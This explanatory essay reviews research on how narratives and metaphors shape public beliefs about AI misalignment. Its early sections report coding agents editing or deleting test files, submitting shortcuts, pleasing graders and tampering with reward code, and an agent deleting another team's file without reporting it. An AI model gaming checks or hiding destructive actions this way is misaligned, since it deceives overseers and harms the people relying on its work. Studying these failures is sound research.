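# How stories, analogies and vivid examples shape what the public believes about AI misalignment

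## Misalignment, mental models and the three things an explainer can change

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers or users did not intend and would not approve of. Most people learn about misalignment from films about machine revolts, comparisons with a genie that grants wishes exactly as worded, or news reports of an agent that broke out of a test, rather than from technical papers. Psychologists and communication researchers have measured how such accounts affect audiences on subjects like climate change and, more recently, AI. Their results are easier to understand with some idea of what misalignment looks like, why it happens and what public opinion studies can measure.

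### An agent that edits the tests

Programmers check their work with tests, short pieces of code that run a program and compare its answers with the right ones. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can read, write and run files by itself, to make the failing tests pass. The agent opens the test file, changes the expected answers to match what the faulty program produces, and reports success. Every test now passes, but the bug is still there. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

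Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the system scores well on a measure without doing the intended task. Editing the tests is the easiest form to picture, though not always the most common. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 clearly stated problems and free access to the test files. No agent altered the tests on more than 1% of the problems, but Anthropic's Claude Code submitted a rough shortcut instead of a general solution on about a fifth. Rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes the results of its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, the tracker showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a figure of 62.8% for another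 Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

People can call such behaviour cheating without knowing the agent's motives. NIST, the American standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it did. But to prevent the next case, people need to know the cause, and there are at least three possibilities.

The agent may have misunderstood the request, because "make the tests pass," taken literally, includes changing the tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Some may have read that statement as permission.

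Another possibility is that the measure used in training rewarded the wrong thing. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of passing tests as a proxy for working code. If editing a test earned full marks during training, the agent may keep editing tests for a programmer who never wanted that. The same problem can arise when people do the grading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

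The system may also have learned an aim that differs from the intended one, even though the measure was sound. "Aim" here means a tendency that steers behaviour in new situations, and it does not imply malice or consciousness. The standard example is a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers were right to reward the coin, but going to that spot had earned the same points throughout training, so they could not tell from the scores which of the two the agent had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects several such cases to show that a correct specification does not guarantee a correct goal.

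Evidence that large language models go wrong in this last way is newer and less settled. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found little sign that wrongly learned goals were a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since examined versions of an OpenAI model saved at several points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught two copies of each version to believe opposite things about what its grader rewards, then measured how much the copies' behaviour differed. Versions from later in training followed the supposed grader's preferences more closely, often against the wishes of users or developers. In a separate example, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 when the request came with a stray note implying that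 a grader rewarded even numbers.

The finding may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on an open model, Olmo 3, and found no such effect. Trying to please a grader is also different from bearing ill will toward people. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, studies have not shown that leading models in public use hold lasting goals incompatible with human safety or control.

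Specialists define misalignment differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists a flawed specification and a wrongly learned goal as the two sources of misalignment. It does not include misunderstanding a user's request. It also describes a case where the two sources combine, in which systems trained in settings that rewarded flattery occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their own reward.

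### Mental models and the remedies they suggest

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something operates, used to predict what it will do and what would fix it. Someone who pictures a thermostat as a tap will turn it to maximum to warm a cold room faster, while someone who pictures it as a switch knows that this only makes the heating run longer at the same rate. Beliefs about AI work in the same way, and each account of the edited test suggests a different fix.

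People who think an AI cheated because it misunderstood its instructions will ask for clearer wording, which does help up to a point. Zhong and colleagues altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description, which made every pass proof of cheating. On small tasks, an instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% under looser wording to 1%. On larger tasks spread over many files, stricter wording cut it only from 66% to 54%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports a similar limit on hacking exercises, where increasingly stern warnings reduced attempts to cheat from 33.0% of tasks to 8.5%. Even a large drop does not prove that the agent had misunderstood, because a system that pursues grader approval might also behave better once the wording hints at what the grader will approve.

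If the training measure is to blame, the remedy is a better training signal, such as one that penalizes cheating detected during training. But Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. They instead confined what a model learned from detected cheats to one set of its parameters, then removed that set. The method worked, but so far only on small models with simple detectors.

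A person who suspects that an AI system has its own aim also has reason to distrust its good test results. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that tries to please the grader and a well-behaved one can look identical while they are being graded. This suspicion leads to outside checks, such as human review, audits during training, or test files that the agent cannot change. These checks can work even if the person's diagnosis is wrong. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening of the task environment lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7%. But outside checks also have gaps. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, read-only tests stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that detected a test and returned the expected answer.

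A mistaken picture does harm even when the worry behind it is reasonable. A voter who blames every failure on careless wording has little reason to want inspections of AI developers. Even the most suspicious-looking act can have an ordinary explanation. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini deleted the testing script in six runs. Its solution was correct each time, and they attributed the deletions to training that had taught it to tidy up its own files.

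### Stories, analogies and vivid examples

A story explains through characters and events, and can absorb its audience as a list of facts rarely does. An analogy carries relations over from a familiar thing, the source, to an unfamiliar one, the target. For example, an AI system's relation to its user can be compared to a genie's relation to the person making a wish. A vivid example is a single concrete case, real or invented, that is easy to picture and remember. Any of these can be called a "narrative explainer".

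Stories, analogies and vivid examples overlap. Faisal describes one of the scenarios in the Gray Swan tests, in which an agent was instructed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This is a vivid example. It becomes a story if a writer gives the people on the other team names and a deadline, and an analogy if the writer uses it to illustrate what a far more powerful system might do to a country's power grid. An experimenter who combines all three in one text and finds readers more worried afterwards cannot tell which element caused the increase. Testing the effect of one element requires a second text that differs only in that element.

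### Concern, understanding and policy support

Studies of explainers about AI misalignment measure three outcomes. Concern is how worried people are. Understanding is how well they can explain why a system misbehaved, predict what it would do in a new situation, or choose a remedy that fits the cause. Policy support is how strongly they favour a specific policy, such as a law requiring outside audits. An explainer that changes one outcome may leave the others unchanged or shift one in the wrong direction.

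In an invented case, a coding agent at a software firm deletes some tests, and the engineers trace this to training that gave credit for passing tests whether or not the code worked. A magazine reports, "The agent had grown tired of being checked. It waited until the engineers went home, then destroyed the only evidence against it." Suppose 400 people read that version and another 400 read an article about railway timetables. On a scale from 0 to 10, the magazine's readers rate their worry about AI at 5.5 on average, and the others at 5.0. When asked why a coding agent might delete its tests, 30% of the magazine's readers choose the faulty scoring, compared with 40% of the others, because many choose resentment instead. The magazine article has raised concern and lowered understanding. Its effect on policy support could go either way, since readers who believe in resentful machines might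 support a ban on coding agents but see no point in a rule about how developers score training tasks.

This imaginary study is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Because chance alone decides who reads what, the groups start out alike, on average, in age, politics and prior worry. The people who read the railway article are the control group, and their answers show how participants would have responded without the text under study.

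Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans sceptical about climate change. Two thirds read one of 60 short news articles about climate change, and the rest read about space exploration or investment in education. Everyone then answered 12 questions and decided how much of a small bonus to give to groups for or against climate policy. The articles raised belief in the seriousness of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations. On average, they did not change support for climate policies, donations or the intention to act, although policy support rose among the milder sceptics. One explanation Tohidi and colleagues offer is that the articles dwelt on the damage and barely mentioned any policy. Other sceptics had wrongly forecast that the articles would backfire by about half a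 standard deviation.

The same gap appears in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, where information about what scientists agree on shifted beliefs in the short run but did not increase donations or the view that policy action was warranted. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, messages also had their greatest effect on beliefs about how far scientists agree, which they directly addressed, and a weaker effect on other climate attitudes. People hold older and more partisan opinions on climate than on AI, so the effect sizes in these studies may not carry over, but each outcome still needs to be measured separately.

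The standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing the difference between two groups by it gives the effect size, written *d*:

*d* = (average of readers − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

In the invented study, where the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the half-point rise in worry is a modest effect of 0.2. If answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the readers will be more worried than the median person in the control group, and a randomly chosen reader will be more worried than a randomly chosen control participant about 56% of the time. No one could spot such a difference by talking to a few readers, and a study needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Still, 0.2 is respectable for a single short text. Tohidi and colleagues compare their result with an average of 0.08 in a meta-analysis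 by Rode and colleagues, which pooled 76 experiments on climate attitudes.

Their participants answered straight after reading, as is common in survey experiments. The text was then still fresh, no one had contradicted it, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A month later, people have forgotten much of what they read and heard other things. Even a fresh effect can be fragile. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people in which a message about scientific agreement raised estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points, but a misleading counter-message shown in the same session erased the gain. The experiment could not measure how quickly any effect faded.

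That requires a delayed follow-up, in which researchers test people again, or for the first time, after days or weeks. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes one. Participants read a warning about misleading climate claims or did an unrelated task, and were then shown such a claim immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. The researchers expected the protection to last 10 days but not 30, and had some participants read the warning again on day 10 to see whether repetition would preserve it.

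## What people already believe: evidence from interviews, open questions and collected metaphors

The effect of an explainer also depends on what its readers already believe. Someone who thinks computers only follow instructions will interpret the story of the edited tests differently from someone who thinks AI systems have feelings. To learn about these existing beliefs, researchers interview people at length, include open questions in surveys or ask people for a metaphor for AI. Most of this work concerns AI in general, so its implications for beliefs about misalignment are partly inferred.

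### The mental-models interview

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) argue in *Our Mental Models Approach* that a warning about a hazard should concentrate on what people need to know and do not know yet. They say risk communications break this rule "remarkably often". People who write warnings often start instead from what specialists find important.

*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, by Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the procedure. Researchers first identify the scientific facts that bear on the audience's decision and draw them as a diagram, with an arrow wherever one factor helps to predict another. They then interview members of the audience, who answer in their own words, and compare the answers with the diagram to find missing facts and false beliefs. Finally, they write a text that supplies those facts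 and corrects those beliefs, and ask test readers to think aloud as they read it.

A good example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. Interviews showed that people thought of radon as a long-lasting contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump, when a householder can easily fix the problem. Someone who believes that radon ruins a house for good has little reason to test for it. These people needed to hear that the remedy is simple, and a leaflet that only stressed the danger could make matters worse.

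Sometimes the experts lack important information. In Kenya, farmers rejected a chemical dip that would have made poultry carcasses safer to eat. The food safety specialists had not known that shoppers refused to buy dipped carcasses because they feared the chemicals.

Interview studies are usually small. Nuclear Engineering International describes one about radiation that stopped at around 15 people in each of four countries, because earlier research had found that further interviews reveal no major new mental models. A sample that small is enough to learn which beliefs exist, but not how common they are, so the full method adds a survey between the interviews and the writing.

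The method is well regarded but has rarely been tested. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches made in early 2014, found over 100 papers that used it. Only 12 tested the resulting text or video, and only five of those reported assigning people at random. All 12 found some benefit, mostly in knowledge, but the researchers had often written both the text and the quiz, which gives their own text an advantage. A knowledge quiz alone would also have missed the main effect of one video, which was about sexually transmitted disease. Women who watched it learned no more than women who read a book or brochure on the subject, but the readers were twice as likely to be diagnosed with such a disease in later clinical tests.

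### Twenty metaphors for AI

Asking people for a metaphor costs much less than interviewing them at length, so researchers can repeat it every month with a thousand people. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each monthly sample matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and had participants complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. Because of gaps in the collection, the data cover 12 months. After the researchers removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, 11,790 metaphors remained.

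To sort the metaphors, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of each one as a list of numbers and groups those whose numbers are close. This produced 50 groups and left about a fifth of the metaphors ungrouped. The team then read the groups and merged related ones until they agreed on 20. For instance, they merged a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients. Finally, the software assigned leftover metaphors to a group if they were similar enough. About 90% of the metaphors ended up in the 20 groups.

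The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Genies made up 4% (498 answers), in a group that also includes wizards and fortune tellers. One participant chose a genie because it "can create positive and negative things". According to Cheng and colleagues, people who made this comparison focused on the seemingly magical scope of what AI can do. In the genie analogy for misalignment, however, the genie is dangerous because it grants a wish exactly as worded. People told that AI is like a genie will probably think of great power, but a writer may have to explain that the genie takes wishes literally.

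Some metaphors leave more room for misalignment than others. Just under a third of the answers were tools, search engines, computers or libraries. These leave little room for it, because something like a calculator can break or be misused but does not pursue anything. The closest match to how developers train AI systems came from the 2% of participants who chose an animal. One compared AI to a dog learning tricks, where "you show it how to do something and reward it for doing good things". People who have accidentally taught a dog to beg at the table already understand something close to reward hacking. Another participant compared AI to a dog that might suddenly bite, which suggests a hidden temperament rather than a badly chosen reward.

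The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The researchers measured how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", as in "he is a teacher". Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. The metaphors also became 41% warmer but implied slightly less competence.

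People's metaphors for AI are modestly related to how much they trust it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups explained another 3%, and adding scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained a further 6%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and the few who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the metaphors caused the trust. People who already trust AI may choose flattering metaphors, and because everyone supplied a metaphor before rating their trust, the metaphor may have influenced the rating.

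### Vivid bad futures and vague good ones

Asking people how AI works reveals little about what they fear it might do. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied a technical subject. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other half in late 2024 and early 2025. The researchers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

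Students easily imagined bad futures, and these resembled films. About a third of the sample used a film as shorthand, including one student who answered, "Like the Matrix!" They described good futures briefly and in domestic terms, with AI doing the washing up, better healthcare and a house that obeyed spoken commands. Only a handful could point to anything hopeful in science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures.

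They may be right, but the interviews cannot establish it. People might find disaster easier to describe than comfort even if they had never heard of the Terminator, because an uprising has a plot. One of the students remarked that a world where everyone is happy offers less drama.

Most of the students believed that films exaggerate a real problem. One said they contain some truth but are "terribly amplified". These students expected a milder version of the problem, and thought anything like a full film plot was 100 to 200 years away. Two others thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic.

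This makes it hard to argue that films simply frighten people, but it is not altogether reassuring. A student who expects a milder version of the Terminator, a little hostile and a century or two away, is still picturing a hostile machine. That picture doesn't include a coding agent that edits tests because its training rewarded passing them, so it gives the student no particular reason to look for one now. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film.

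By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar programs. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought using a chatbot had shown that the films exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a program could already converse so well. Each round had 30 students, all at universities in one city, so the contrast is only suggestive.

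### Programmed machines and machines without feelings

The Budapest students were asked to describe imagined futures, whereas Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans why they rejected a specific warning. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the statement to new respondents, asked for their reasons and sorted the answers of the 31.2% who disagreed.

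Most of the objections had little to do with how AI works. Among those who disagreed, 36% thought other problems, such as climate change, mattered more, 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. Some answers fit more than one category. Fewer respondents made claims about the technology itself, with 8.8% saying that AI would remain under human control and 5.0% that it could not do harm, typically because it was not sentient or had no emotions. The two respondents who objected that AI has no body made up 0.6%, so 5.0% must be fewer than twenty people. With so few people, the answers show that such beliefs exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

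Several people in the control group thought of AI as ordinary software. One wrote that it "will only do as programed", and another asked why nobody could simply switch the computer off. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the line behind each action, but nobody wrote a line telling a coding agent to edit the tests. Someone who does not know this will look for a careless or malicious programmer.

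The objection about feelings contains a different mistake. One respondent saw no reason for AI systems to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion". This assumes that a machine needs feelings to have an aim, and is safe without one. But the agent in the coin game had no feelings about coins and still kept running to the wrong place. This sceptic and a viewer who fears a vengeful robot both think the danger comes from emotion, and disagree only about whether machines have any. An explainer that describes the machine as having a grudge will encourage the viewer's mistake and be easy for the sceptic to rebut.

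*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people connect feelings with independent aims. In three pilot studies, 374 Americans described what they understood by autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Their idea of sentience included free will as well as pain and pleasure.

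Four experiments followed, with 2,702 participants in total. Everyone read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, the breeze gave Corion intense pleasure. Control groups read about a Corion that was neither autonomous nor sentient. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the last two tested every combination of the two traits.

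Readers inferred traits that the text didn't mention. When it described only Corion's feelings, they judged Corion far more autonomous than the control group did (*d* = 1.64). When it described only autonomy, they judged Corion more sentient (*d* = 1.30). The effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell to a *d* of about 0.4 (converted from the published statistics) once the text gave information about both.

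Autonomy also raised worry more reliably than sentience did. In all three experiments that varied autonomy, readers of the autonomous version were more inclined to think that AI might harm people, with effects of about 0.28, 0.24 and 0.11. Sentience raised this worry only in the second experiment (*d* = 0.32), where the text said nothing about autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that feelings seem threatening when readers take them as a sign of independence, and some exploratory analyses of the fourth experiment support this. If so, a writer could tell people that AI systems have no feelings without making them complacent, as long as the same text explains that a system can still act on aims nobody gave it. This is a guess, because the experiments tested descriptions of Corion rather than explanations of risk.

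The greater worry did not consistently come with more support for bans on advanced AI. Autonomy had no detectable effect on that support in any experiment. Sentience raised it in the second experiment, lowered it slightly in the third and had no effect in the fourth, which was the largest. The questions covered sweeping measures, such as a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", so the answers are little evidence of whether readers would have wanted outside audits.

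By the definition used here, an assistant that abandons its calculations to read about the weather is mildly misaligned, unless someone wanted it to do that. But no one asked the participants why Corion had changed its goal. Some may have attributed the change to curiosity, and others to a fault.

### When experts and the public disagree

The mental-models method uses expert knowledge as the standard for assessing lay beliefs. This works well for radon, but it is less obvious whose knowledge should be the standard for the future of AI.

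*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academics who work on AI with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71 that ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 34.7 among the public and 19.3 among the experts. The average benefit rating was −5.2 among the public, slightly toward the "useless" end of the scale, and 15.3 among the experts.

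The experts and the public also weighed risk and benefit differently. Views of the benefits counted about three times as much as views of the risks in predicting how positively experts rated AI overall, and about twice as much for the public. Petrova's account of the published study, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026), reports that ordinary citizens had high expectations of existential threats, including a total loss of human control, while the experts thought such outcomes highly unlikely.

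It would be rash for a campaigner to treat these differences between experts and the public as public errors to correct. The survey dates from early 2023, before most of the evidence about coding agents that cheat. The experts were mainly German academics, half of them with five years' experience or less, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI. Experts and laypeople can also agree on the facts but disagree about what matters. Brauner and colleagues cite earlier work on nanotechnology in which differences in values explained part of a similar gap.

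The ratings also don't show what respondents had in mind. Of two people who think AI will probably escape human control, one might imagine a robot army and the other a badly trained trading program. Interviews can bring out such differences. Brauner and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Jensen and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups said that AI systems reflect the values and biases of their creators. That is often true, but it leaves out the case where the developers meant well and training produced a different aim anyway. Because experts and the public share this belief, comparing their answers would not expose the omission, which could still leave people unprepared for misalignment. The interviewees' views on the remedy were sounder, since many wanted human oversight where the stakes are high.

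### Where beliefs come from and whether people use them

People are poor judges of where they got their ideas. Of the 60 students in Budapest, only eight said science fiction had not influenced them, yet seven of those eight brought it up unprompted. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

However, mentioning a film does not prove that the film produced the belief. A person who worries about losing control of AI because of something that happened at work may say "Terminator" since everyone will know what they mean. Surveys that compare the attitudes of people who watch more and less science fiction have a related weakness, because people choose what they watch. Survey experiments avoid both problems.

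It is also unclear how far the beliefs people report guide their judgements. A participant may write "a genie" only because they were asked for a metaphor, and never think of it again. Beliefs about causes seem more likely to affect judgements. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites research in which people's beliefs about the causes of climate change predicted which policies they preferred for limiting it. But policy preferences could instead shape beliefs about causes, since someone who dislikes a fuel tax has a motive to doubt that fuel is to blame. A stronger test would be to give people an unfamiliar case and see whether their stated beliefs predict what they expect to happen and what they would do about it.

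None of the AI studies described here ran that test for misalignment, or asked people to explain a misaligned system's behaviour. The objections Rethink Priorities collected come closest, but they came from people who disagreed with a sentence about extinction. An interview study in the style of Morgan and colleagues could start with the coding agent that edited the tests. Interviewers would ask people why the agent did it, what it might do on its next job and what would stop it. The expert diagram would need separate branches for a misread request, a faulty training measure and a wrongly learned aim. The most useful answers might be the ones with no place on the diagram, such as that the machine was resentful or that someone planted a line of code. A survey could then count how many people hold each belief, so writers would know which ones deserve an explainer.

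## Experiments on stories about other risks

Writers who want to correct false beliefs about AI need to know whether a story can change those beliefs. Most experiments on this question use stories about crime, illness, prejudice or climate change. There are enough experiments to estimate how much a typical story persuades its audience, and some show that readers also pick up false beliefs from fiction.

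### How stories may persuade

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call a reader's absorption in a story narrative transportation. The reader's attention, mental images and feelings all centre on the story, and real-world facts that might contradict it become harder to recall. For example, someone reading a story about a murder in a shopping mall mostly wants to know what happens next, while someone reading an article arguing that malls are dangerous can argue back, perhaps by recalling hundreds of uneventful trips.

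Absorption in a story may then weaken readers' resistance to its message. Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and need a separate effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader is reluctant to stop and make that effort. Storytellers also rarely say that they are trying to persuade anyone, so readers have less reason to be on guard.

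Characters may make stories more persuasive too. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, explain that people who feel close to a character tend to trust that character, and so accept ideas they would otherwise dispute. Vividly imagining an event may also affect readers somewhat as living through it would.

Stories are also easy to remember, because each event leads to the next. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, cite a theory that people naturally organize information as stories and remember it longer in that form than as abstract statements. Stories could therefore help explain misalignment. A reader who remembers that an agent earned points for every passing test can work out why it edited the tests. But if the story says the agent resented its programmers, the reader may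 remember that cause just as well.

### A murder at the mall

Green and Brock measured transportation with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rated each one on a seven-point scale, so total scores could range from 15 to 105.

Green and Brock's main story, "Murder at the Mall", came from a bestselling book by Sherwin Nuland about how people die. A psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, to death at a mall she is visiting with her college-age sister. To check the scale, Green and Brock wrote a version in which Katie meets a clown blowing bubbles and gets the giggles. The average transportation score was 74 for the murder version and 62 for the clown version.

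Nuland was describing the physiology of dying and never argued that malls are unsafe or that psychiatric patients need supervision. Green and Brock asked readers about these beliefs because the events in the story imply them. Across three experiments with 440 students, the more absorbed half of readers gave answers closer to what the story implied. In the first experiment, they scored 96 out of 120 on a measure of support for restricting psychiatric patients, compared with 87 for the less absorbed half. The gap was smaller in the next two experiments, but the combined results were unlikely to be due to chance.

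These comparisons don't prove that absorption changed anyone's mind, since people who already fear violence might find a murder story more gripping. To check for this, Green and Brock had 50 students state their beliefs five to nine weeks before reading the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

A fourth experiment directly varied how absorbed readers were. Its story, "Two Were Left", follows a boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe. Each resists the urge to kill the other for food, and a pilot rescues them both. Some students paid attention to the story. Others looked for words that would be too hard for a fourth-grade reader, a task designed to keep them from becoming absorbed in the plot. Another 135 students read an unrelated story or none at all.

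Everyone then rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale. The students who had paid attention to the story averaged 4.86, the word hunters 4.65 and the control group 4.50. The first two groups differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Some of that difference may reflect comprehension, because the word hunters remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. It remained significant when they adjusted for another measure of comprehension instead.

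The researchers also varied how they labeled the story, telling some students it was factual and others it was fiction. In the third experiment, they told some that the murder came from a doctor's dream. The label did not affect how absorbed students were, and it rarely affected their beliefs. Many students in the early experiments could not recall the label correctly, which might have explained the result, so in the fourth experiment students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before starting. Almost all of them remembered the label afterwards, and the fictional version still changed beliefs as much as the factual one.

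There were exceptions, but they don't consistently show that readers discount fiction. In the second experiment, among students who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the murder was real gave answers closer to the story on two of the four belief measures. In the first experiment, one difference went in the opposite direction.

In the second experiment, Green and Brock also asked readers to go back through the text and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, compared with more than 10 for the less absorbed half. This fits the idea that absorption suppresses doubt, but noticing false details could also make it harder for readers to stay absorbed.

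### What the pooled experiments show

Single experiments with students are a weak basis for a general estimate. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.35. The correlations were 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the last figure rests on only five studies.

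A newer analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), gives a somewhat lower overall figure. It pooled randomized experiments with films, television, radio dramas and podcasts. In 63 comparisons with people who received no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.24. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.14 to 0.33. The averages were 0.32 for beliefs, 0.28 for attitudes, 0.30 for intentions and 0.21 for behaviour. Only four studies measured salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they think important. Their average was 0.16, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46, so it remains unclear whether stories make people give an issue higher priority.

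Such averages can be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures, a problem called publication bias. One common symptom is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Rahmani and colleagues found almost no relation between a study's size and its result. Oschatz and Marker also found no clear sign of publication bias in their analysis of delayed effects, but they warn that the available tests are imperfect.

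One of Rahmani and colleagues' coding rules may have inflated their average. When it was unclear which way a story should push its audience, they recorded only the size of the effect, so a shift in either direction counted as positive. They do not report how many findings this affected.

The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories and 0.28 online, but only 0.11 in field experiments, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.30. People in a laboratory have to sit through the film, but at home they can talk over it or leave the room. A campaign about AI would reach people in conditions more like the field experiments, so its organizers should probably expect an effect closer to 0.11 than to 0.32.

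All these figures compare a story with no message or an irrelevant one. Stories have only a small advantage over a plain account of the same facts, which is the comparison that matters to a writer who has already decided to explain misalignment. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies of health messages and found a correlation of 0.063, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.13. Stories in audio and video had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Oschatz and Marker put the immediate advantage of stories over other messages at 0.14. Rahmani and colleagues estimated 0.23 from 14 comparisons, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.60, so there may be no advantage.

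Stories have almost no advantage in changing beliefs. Oschatz and Marker estimated the advantage at 0.02 immediately after exposure, and Rahmani and colleagues estimated it at 0.01. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, links narrative evidence more closely to feelings and intentions, and statistical evidence more closely to beliefs and attitudes. A clear article may therefore work as well as a story for someone who mainly wants readers to know why an agent edited its tests.

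*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* tested a climate story in several formats. Researchers randomly assigned 1,085 British adults to read scientific information about climate change, read an unrelated story, or receive the climate story as text, audio or animation. They found that the animation could raise donations.

Stories may have a bigger advantage in attracting an audience. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people will watch a drama on a subject they would avoid in a lecture, and several of their studies found that participants enjoyed stories more. But none of the experiments comparing stories with other messages let people choose whether to watch, so this advantage remains a plausible guess.

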